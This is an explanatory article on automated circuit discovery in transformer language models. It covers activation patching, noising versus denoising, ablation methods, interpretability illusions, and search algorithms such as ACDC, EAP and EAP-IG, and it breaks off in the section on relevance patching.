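# Automated circuit discovery and neuron clustering for the causal analysis of neural network predictions

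## Circuits, neurons and the question of what caused a prediction

Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of a trained neural network that produced a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation. A trained network has millions or billions of numerical weights. Anyone with a copy can inspect them all, but the weights are not labelled with what they do, because engineers design only the training procedure, which then determines each weight's role. So when a language model completes a sentence correctly, it is usually unclear which of its parts produced the completion, or how.

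Researchers first looked for circuits in image classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the modern "circuits" programme to a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, who described vision networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Others then applied the idea to language models, at first by hand. More recently they have begun to automate the work, with programs that score a network's internal parts, group them by function, label the groups in words and test the labels by interfering with the network.

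### Inside a transformer

The language models in this research are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of how much more probable the model makes one answer than another.

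Between input and output, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, plus position information in some models. Each layer then adds two things to it, the output of an attention block and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

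r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention output, m(i) is the MLP output and r(0) is the embedding.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and a(i) is the sum of their outputs. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as moving information from one token to another. An MLP block, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a much longer list of numbers, passes them through a nonlinear function, and projects the list back down to the stream's size. An MLP neuron is one entry in that longer list, read after the nonlinear function and before the projection.

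The plus signs in the formula matter a great deal. Written out over all L layers, the final stream is

r(L) = r(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

The model computes its logits by rescaling this vector and multiplying it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, including u(Mary) for "Mary" and u(John) for "John". Apart from the rescaling, the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit is the dot product of r(L) with u(Mary) − u(John), so it too splits into a sum with one term for each head and each MLP block. A head with a large positive term directly raises the "Mary" logit relative to the "John" logit.

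Heads and MLP blocks also act indirectly. The input to a head in layer 5 is a sum that includes everything layers 1 to 4 wrote, so a head in layer 1 can influence it even if the layers in between add nothing relevant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that this is why researchers can draw the whole model as a directed graph. Each part is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first can feed the second, including between layers that are not adjacent. Information only runs forward, so the graph has no loops. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,000 edges even in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

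### Circuits and their units

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's computational graph that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. The definition doesn't specify what the nodes should be. Many studies use components, meaning single attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Others use individual MLP neurons, which greatly increases the number of nodes. The models that Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 components but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

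Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a neuron that matters for a prediction may still be hard to describe. A common but disputed remedy is to replace neurons with learned features, which are the entries of a separately trained dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reconstruct a vector of activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary but learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

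### Correlation, decoding and cause

If a unit inside a model is more active whenever the right answer is "Austin", that correlation is weak evidence about how the model works. Evidence that the answer is decodable is somewhat stronger. This means a researcher can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to recover the answer from the activations of a group of units. But a probe only shows that the information is present. To show that a unit helps cause the answer, the researcher has to change its activation, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes.

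A probe can decode information from a unit that has no effect on the network's output. If one unit computes x + y exactly and every later layer multiplies that unit by zero, a probe will recover the sum perfectly, but deleting the unit will not change the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make this point formally with a small constructed network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, and conclude that probes cannot directly measure causal properties.

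Information that a probe can decode from activations can also differ from what affects the prediction in trained networks, not just constructed ones. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then copied activations between images with different counts. In the final layers, probes decoded the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on the same patches, but the swap could change a prediction of one to two. This is one small model on synthetic images, but it shows that the mismatch can occur in both directions.

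Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They started from a probe for truthfulness and split its direction into learned features. The model's True/False answer was sensitive to some of the features that weighed most in the probe, and removing sets of these flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups shrank when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12% against 8.5%), so the original gap probably overstates the difference, though the order of the three groups stayed the same.

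Neural networks are convenient subjects for causal experiments because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, they are closed systems in which a researcher can observe and set every internal value. For example, a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change a single number the second time. It is still difficult to decide which changes to make and to find a description of the results that is simpler than the network itself.

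### Mary, John and a circuit found by hand

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

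Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. At each stage they used a form of activation patching, replacing a head's activations with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how the logit difference changed. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect on it. The ones that favoured the right answer act at the last token, give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and copy whichever name they attend to. The researchers called these name mover heads.

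Four earlier heads steer the prediction towards "Mary" by reducing the name movers' attention to "John". These four depend on heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has already appeared. Some of these attend to the first "John", while others attend to the token after it, using information that further heads pass one position along. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that make the right answer less likely and a set of backup heads that take over the copying only when the name movers are disabled.

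With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average activation, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. If the circuit works by spotting the repeated name, then an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should confuse the model. Adding one raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, whereas an extra "John" did no harm. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. A larger gap in their account is that they left the MLP blocks running throughout. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads explain only the attention heads' part of the computation.

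### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The other standard example is a two-step question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, as a person would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

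To find out, the researchers used transcoder features to build an attribution graph, a weighted graph that runs from the input tokens through internal units to the output logits. They then grouped related features by hand into supernodes, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The graph contained both a path through "Texas" and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes a stand-in for the model, they tested the path through "Texas" in the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the pair Dallas and Austin.

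### From hand work to a pipeline

These are among the best analyses in the field, and they took a lot of work. Conmy and colleagues call the reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours. Anthropic said in March 2025 that understanding the circuits its method finds takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, say that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take one person between six months and a year of full-time work. Patel and colleagues had a language model annotate a thousand, at a cost of a few cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for a dense one. Researchers also can't assume that an analysis of one model will hold for another. When Wang and colleagues took a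 first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name.

Automated pipelines differ in their details, but the work falls into five steps.

1. *Choose prompts and a metric.* The prompts should bring out one behaviour, and the metric should measure it with a single number. For IOI that number is the logit difference between the two names. For the capitals task, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 two-step questions and used the sum of the model's five highest logits.

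2. *Score the units.* Running a separate experiment on each of several hundred thousand neurons would be slow. Most pipelines therefore estimate each unit's effect from gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes as an activation changes. One backward pass through the network can yield a score for every unit.

3. *Keep a circuit.* The program discards units or connections that score below some threshold. What survives depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

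4. *Group and label the units.* Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a pipeline that automates this step, cluster neurons that respond to the same input tokens and push the same output logits. One language model then proposes a description of each cluster, and another tries to predict the cluster's behaviour from the description alone.

5. *Intervene to test.* A label like "Texas" is a guess about what a group of units does. To check it, researchers turn the group up or down, which they call steering, and see whether the output changes in the way the label predicts.

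Intervening on a group of neurons can produce results that contradict the group's label. In their earlier study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected. Steering the "state" group did not change the model's top answer.

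## What activation patching measures

Activation patching swaps activations between prompts. Wang and colleagues used it to find the Mary-and-John circuit, and most later claims about what a head or neuron does depend on it. Two versions of the method can give opposite results for the same component.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure along these lines:

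1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one key respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one of the prompts and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the activation of one chosen part with the saved value. All later layers compute their outputs from the altered value.
4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of an unpatched run.
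5. Repeat for every part of interest.

The second prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. Using "The Louvre is in" finds parts that handle the landmark, while using the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds parts that represent the language. Parts that do the same thing on both prompts have nearly the same activation on both, so patching them changes almost nothing, however much the model depends on them.

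### Noising and denoising

The researcher can copy activations in either direction. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into a run on the clean prompt and measures how much of the behaviour the model loses. *Denoising* puts a clean value into a run on the corrupted prompt and measures how much of the behaviour comes back.

Let Y be the metric, usually the logit difference, and let Y(clean, M = corrupted) be its value when the model runs on the clean prompt but part M has its activation from the corrupted one. Then

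noising effect (NIE) = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M = corrupted)

denoising effect (PIE) = Y(corrupted, M = clean) − Y(corrupted)

The abbreviations come from causal statistics and stand for the natural and the pure indirect effect. They often cause confusion. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect corresponds to denoising, whereas they and others now use the name for noising.

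Two small networks show how much the two effects can differ. Each takes an input x, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and copies it to two hidden units, a and b. One network outputs the smaller of a and b, and the other outputs the larger.

| Network | Clean output | Corrupted output | Noising a | Denoising a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 1 − min(0, 1) = 1 | min(1, 0) − 0 = 0 |
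| y = max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 1 − max(0, 1) = 0 | max(1, 0) − 0 = 1 |

The results for b are the same. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as AND and OR gates. In the min network both units are necessary, so corrupting either one destroys the answer and restoring only one doesn't recover it. In the max network either unit is enough. A researcher who ran only noising on the max network would conclude that neither unit matters, even though the output depends only on these two.

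These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. Noising tests whether a part is necessary while everything else is intact, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient while everything else is corrupted. The effect of unit a on the output is defined only for a given state of unit b. The scores also can't be read as shares of credit, because in the min network the two noising effects add up to 2 while the output changed by only 1.

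Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gap between the two scores the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE

It is +1 in the min network and −1 in the max network. It measures how much a part's effect depends on the state of everything else. They also prove that, for a smooth network, the interaction is a product of three things:

INT = δ(M) · H · δ(B)

Here δ(M) is the change in the part's output between the two prompts, δ(B) is the change in everything that bypasses the part, and H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the rest of the network. If the later layers respond linearly, H is zero and the two directions agree. They also nearly agree if the two prompts are very similar.

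Trained models fit this prediction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small by each score. On a grammar task whose prompts differ only in one singular or plural word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.51 when it replaced them all with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10 on a task about completing a range of years.

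Noising and denoising also rank some very important heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit differently. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, has the largest denoising effect of all the heads (2.58) but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.29). Noising it leaves the other heads that favour "Mary" intact, and some of them can compensate for its loss. The early heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. All nine are among the top 26 under noising, but only one is under denoising, because their signal is useless unless later heads are also in a state to use it.

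Denoising can also miss earlier parts when parts work in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. So a successful denoising patch shows that the required information passes through a part, but not that the model needs nothing upstream of it.

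### What to put in an activation's place

Noising is one form of ablation, which means removing a part's contribution. Noising needs a suitable corrupted prompt, which may not exist for broad behaviours. In that case, researchers replace the part's activation with a value that does not depend on a matched prompt, most simply zero or the part's average activation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that ablating part of a model should show how well the model could have performed a task without that part. They point out that replacing an activation deletes information about the current prompt, which is the loss the researcher wants to measure, but can also do harm by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation from a sentence about Alice might make later layers process "Alice", or give them contradictory signals that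 they never encountered in training.

To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson use gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original's. No replacement that doesn't depend on the current prompt can change the predictions less on average. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better than the best constant. Inserting the value from a randomly chosen prompt amounts to picking a constant at random, so the expected change is an average over constants and can't be below the minimum.

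The comparison of methods covers the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. In the table, the counterfactual prompt is the same sentence with the names replaced by random, distinct ones.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What the effect measures | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Loss of everything the part writes | 0.590 |
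| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | Loss of what varies between prompts | 0.825 |
| Resample | Value on another random prompt | The same loss, plus false information from that prompt | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual prompt | Value on a matched prompt without the key information | Loss of the difference between the two prompts | 1 |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | Smallest loss possible with a fixed value | 0.907 |

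For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage that the older methods measured therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

The optimal constant isn't the right choice for every purpose, though. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt in the task, which raises the logits of all names. Mean and optimal ablation would both give it a score of zero, since a constant can replace it perfectly, while zero ablation would reveal its contribution. Patching with counterfactual prompts similarly misses parts that do the same thing on both prompts, which is often what researchers want. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds parts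 that distinguish the politicians and misses any part that merely makes the answer a country.

The choice of ablation does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani used zero ablation to test circuits across six tasks and five models, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. But with a correlation of 0.59 between zero and counterfactual ablation, how one method ranks individual parts is a poor guide to how the other ranks them.

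### Direct and total effects

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of the patched part. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) illustrates this with three nodes, where node A feeds node B both directly and through node C. If a researcher overwrites A, the change in B is A's *total* effect. If the researcher overwrites only the value that B receives directly from A, and C still receives the original, the change in B is A's *direct* effect.

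Suppose B = A + C and C = 2A. Changing A from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 3 on B, of which 1 is direct and 2 comes through C. If C = −A instead, the direct effect is still 1, but the change in C cancels it, so the total effect is 0 and an ordinary patch on A would show no effect on B.

Path patching isolates one connection between two parts of a model, a sender and a receiver. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the sender's output with its corrupted value in the receiver's input only. In a transformer, the receiver's input is a sum that includes the sender's output, so the researcher can simply subtract the clean output and add the corrupted one.

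Path patching can separate arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two cases. In the first, one part affects the output only through another part. In the second, it affects the output directly, while the other part boosts or dampens the signal. Patching whole parts gives the same result in both cases, but path patching shows an effect along the direct path only in the second. Wang and colleagues also used path patching to work backwards from the output, connection by connection. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to recover the same circuit by patching single heads, but they missed most of the name movers. They concluded that the original result had needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

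Many intermediate quantities lie between the direct and the total effect, one for each choice of which downstream parts to hold fixed. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored the name movers as a group and found a noising effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. To prevent downstream heads from compensating, they then held these heads at their clean values, averaging over many choices of which heads to hold. The name movers' score rose to 1.16, and the backups' fell to 0.60. The 0.14 score is the relevant one for predicting what would happen if someone removed the name movers from the running model, while the 1.16 score better describes what they contribute when nobody intervenes.

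### Activations the model never produces

A common objection to all of these experiments is that patching may put the network in a state that no real prompt would cause, so its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

The clearest evidence for this concerns an early method that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping the tokens for similar ones. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as token swaps did in the middle MLP layers. In the indirect object task, the name movers attended to the other name just as strongly when the names were swapped, but after noise they split their attention between the two, 26% to 21%. Restoring the clean activations of the four heads that direct their attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but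 only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing information. They do not claim that all results obtained with noise are wrong, and token swaps gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic problems.

Natural prompts reduce the problem but can't eliminate it, since every patched run mixes two prompts. In the min network above, both hidden units copy the same input, so no input makes one of them 1 and the other 0. Yet setting them to those values shows that the output needs both. Any experiment that separates two parts that always change together has to create a combination the network never produces. An unnatural state is therefore a reason to interpret a patching result with caution, but it doesn't refute the result.

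The danger is greater when researchers patch only part of an activation. Concepts may correspond to directions that mix many neurons, so some methods replace an activation's value along one direction and leave the rest alone. For a direction v of length 1,

h(patched) = h + (p′ − p)v

where p is the projection of the current activation h on v, and p′ is the projection of the activation from the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output in just the expected way even though the model does not use that direction.

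Their toy network copies its input to its output through three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 2·h2 + h3

Unit h3 carries the signal. Unit h1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, so it is *disconnected*. Unit h2 could affect the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*. Patching from input 1 into input 0 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal between h1 and h2, changes the hidden state from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0). The output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, the same as for input 1, although the patch did not change h3. The patch transferred the difference between the two inputs from h1 to h2, where it could affect the output.

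An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and projects them down to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues studied an MLP block that lies between the name movers and the heads that steer them, but contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for one that encodes which of the two names comes first. Patching along that direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire block raised it by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

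In the residual stream, by contrast, the same search found a patch that cut the logit difference by 140.7%, so on average the other name had the higher logit. With the disconnected portion removed, the patch still cut the difference by 127.5%.

Several developers of distributed alignment search responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object to the word "illusion" and argue that natural activations also vary along disconnected directions, so there is no reason to expect a faithful direction to avoid them. They calculate that even h3, which actually carries the signal in the toy network, keeps only 20% of its effect without its disconnected portion.

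That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full effect, but so does rescaling the remainder of the misleading diagonal. This happens because the toy network has a single output, so only one direction of its hidden space matters, and both remainders point along it. The toy network therefore illustrates the problem well but can't show whether the test for it works.

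Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The patch in the MLP block made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything because they have seen figures around 85% in other work. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a part is important if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if the answer rarely changes. In another experiment, on recalling facts, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably would not work for any other fact, which seems right.

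The two groups agree more on their measurements than on how to describe them. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name-order signal and got a success rate of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. Under either description, a direction found by optimisation is suspect if patching it works but patching the whole component does nothing.

Several intervention methods produce activations that differ from the model's natural ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders and patches along the average difference between two groups of activations. They compared patched and natural activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the amount of movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all of these methods, the distance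 was greater than between two samples of natural activations, even where the patches changed the model's behaviour as intended. So a patch that produces the right output does not show that the model passed through a state it normally uses.

### What a patching result licenses

Even a patch that avoids these problems supports a fairly narrow claim, because its outcome depends on which words the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the indirect object task, they found at most one of the three name movers by patching single heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant.

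The outcome also depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains two heads that push against the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original right answer was 0.0005. Restoring either head couldn't lower this probability noticeably, so they detected the two heads only when they measured the logit difference, which has no lower limit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model may reduce its confidence in the wrong answer and look like a partial recovery of the right one.

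A patching result supports a narrow claim, for example, "In GPT-2 small, on sentences from the indirect object templates, replacing the activation of head 9 in layer 9 with its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names lowers the mean logit difference by 0.29." This claim specifies the model, the metric, the prompt pair, the baseline and the direction of the patch. It is causal because the researcher changed one thing and measured the effect. The result does not show that the head is unimportant, that it has the same function in other sentences, or that GPT-2 medium has a similar head. To support a claim about how the model does the task, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that vary every quantity the proposed circuit is supposed to track, and giving everything outside the circuit corrupted values.

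## How algorithms search for a circuit

Testing a connection by patching requires a new run of the model, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, or edges, between its parts. A circuit could be any subset of them, so nobody can test every candidate. Some search algorithms instead test edges one at a time and never revisit a decision, some estimate every edge's effect at once from gradients, and others learn which edges to keep.

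### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues designed Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) to imitate researchers who work backwards from a model's output by hand. The researcher supplies the model's graph, a set of clean prompts, a corrupted prompt for each, and a threshold τ. The program then does the following:

1. Start with the whole graph and sort its parts from output to input.
2. Take the first part and one of the edges that lead into it. Replace the value that travels along this edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
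3. Run the model and measure how far its predictions now are from those of the intact model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.
4. If the divergence rose by less than τ, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next part, until the search reaches the input.

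The surviving edges are the circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the hand-found circuit and which together covered all five of its component types.

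ACDC did less well elsewhere, and its results depend heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. It performed poorly with corrupted activations but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. In the indirect object task, when the metric was the logit difference, it missed the heads that push against the right answer. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

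The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order of its tests. The network from the previous section outputs the larger of two identical units, a and b. If ACDC tests a first, corrupting it changes nothing because b still carries the signal, so ACDC permanently deletes a. It then keeps b, the only unit left. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one of their experiments on a real model.

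The threshold also gives less control than it seems to, because it limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. ACDC may make 30,000 deletions, so with τ = 0.01 the permitted damage adds up to 300, which is too high to be a useful limit in practice.

The biggest drawback is the amount of computation, since every test needs a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small and needed between 3,401 and 19,940 passes for each circuit. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) counted 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters. Each pass through that model is also far slower.

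Researchers have mostly switched to gradient-based scores for large-scale work. Li and Subramani, for example, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, which would take a great deal of compute if every component needed its own run. ACDC remains useful as a reference because it finds some of the smallest circuits.

### Estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces the experiments with a calculation. Let e be the value that travels along one edge, and let Y(e) be the metric when the edge carries e and everything else runs on the clean prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates Y by a straight line through the clean value:

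Y(e corrupted) ≈ Y(e clean) + (e corrupted − e clean) · ∂Y/∂e

The noising effect of the edge is Y(e clean) − Y(e corrupted), so

noising effect ≈ (e clean − e corrupted) · ∂Y/∂e

Here ∂Y/∂e is the gradient at the clean value. Suppose the edge carries 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the metric rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in e. The estimated effect is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. When e is a vector, the product is a dot product.

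EAP takes little compute because each part adds up its inputs, so a small change in any one input has the same effect as an equal change in the total. EAP therefore needs one gradient per receiving part rather than one per edge, and a single backward pass computes them all. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the activation differences. EAP then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

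Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits found by hand for three tasks. EAP recovered the circuit better than ACDC on two of them, and ACDC with KL divergence was better on the third. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the measurements that ACDC makes.

EAP's estimates aren't very accurate. On a task that involves completing the documentation of a Python function, Syed and colleagues compared the estimated effects with the real ones and found an R² of only 0.27. They concluded that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. EAP probably succeeds anyway because a score can be off by that much and still separate an important edge from the thousands that do almost nothing. In the indirect object task, only six edges outside the circuit found by hand had scores beyond ±0.25.

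Syed and colleagues acknowledge, though, that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for judging these algorithms. They also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone, so they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

EAP fails when the gradient is zero, because every edge then gets a score of 0. This always happens with KL divergence, because the intact model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

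### Averaging the gradient along a path

A flat gradient can also mislead when the metric is not at a minimum. Suppose the metric depends on one unit v as

m(v) = min(v, 1)

with v = 3 on the clean prompt and v = 0 on the corrupted one. The unit is saturated at 3, so small changes there make no difference. The true effect of corrupting it is m(3) − m(0) = 1. The slope at the clean end is 0, so the gradient estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. The slope at the corrupted end is 1, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. One estimate misses the unit entirely and the other triples its effect.

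Averaging the slope along the way from 0 to 3 solves the problem. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1. This technique is called integrated gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG, which scores an edge as

(e clean − e corrupted) · (1/m) Σ g(k), for k = 1 to m

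where m is now the number of steps, and g(k) is the gradient with respect to the receiving part's input when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts. The blend mixes their token embeddings, with a share k/m from the clean prompt.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps, so EAP-IG needs about five times as many gradient computations as EAP. Five steps are rather few for the toy unit. With five steps, v takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 only at 0.6, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. With ten steps, the estimate is 0.9.

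EAP-IG remains approximate in a real model, however many steps it uses. In the toy example, v moves in a straight line and nothing else changes, so calculus guarantees the right answer. In EAP-IG, only the input embeddings move in a straight line. An internal activation takes whatever path the blended prompts produce, and every other activation changes at the same time. The blends are also unnatural inputs. Syed and colleagues looked at some of EAP's worst estimates in the Python task and found that all of them involved edges from the embeddings. They suspected that averages of embeddings disturb the model. A related method interpolates between internal activations instead, but Hanna and colleagues found it slower, especially in deep models, and it performed about as well.

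On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, though circuits built from real patching scores were sometimes better than both. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the model's predictions on a blended prompt differ from those on the clean one, which makes the gradient at the blended prompt no longer zero.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

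Relevance patching (RelP) takes a different approach to unreliable gradients. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept EAP's multiplication but replaced the ordinary gradient with one from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining which parts of an input led to a prediction. The forward pass stays as it was. During the backward pass, the program treats certain quantities as constants:

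| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The input divided by a measure of its overall size | Freezes the divisor |
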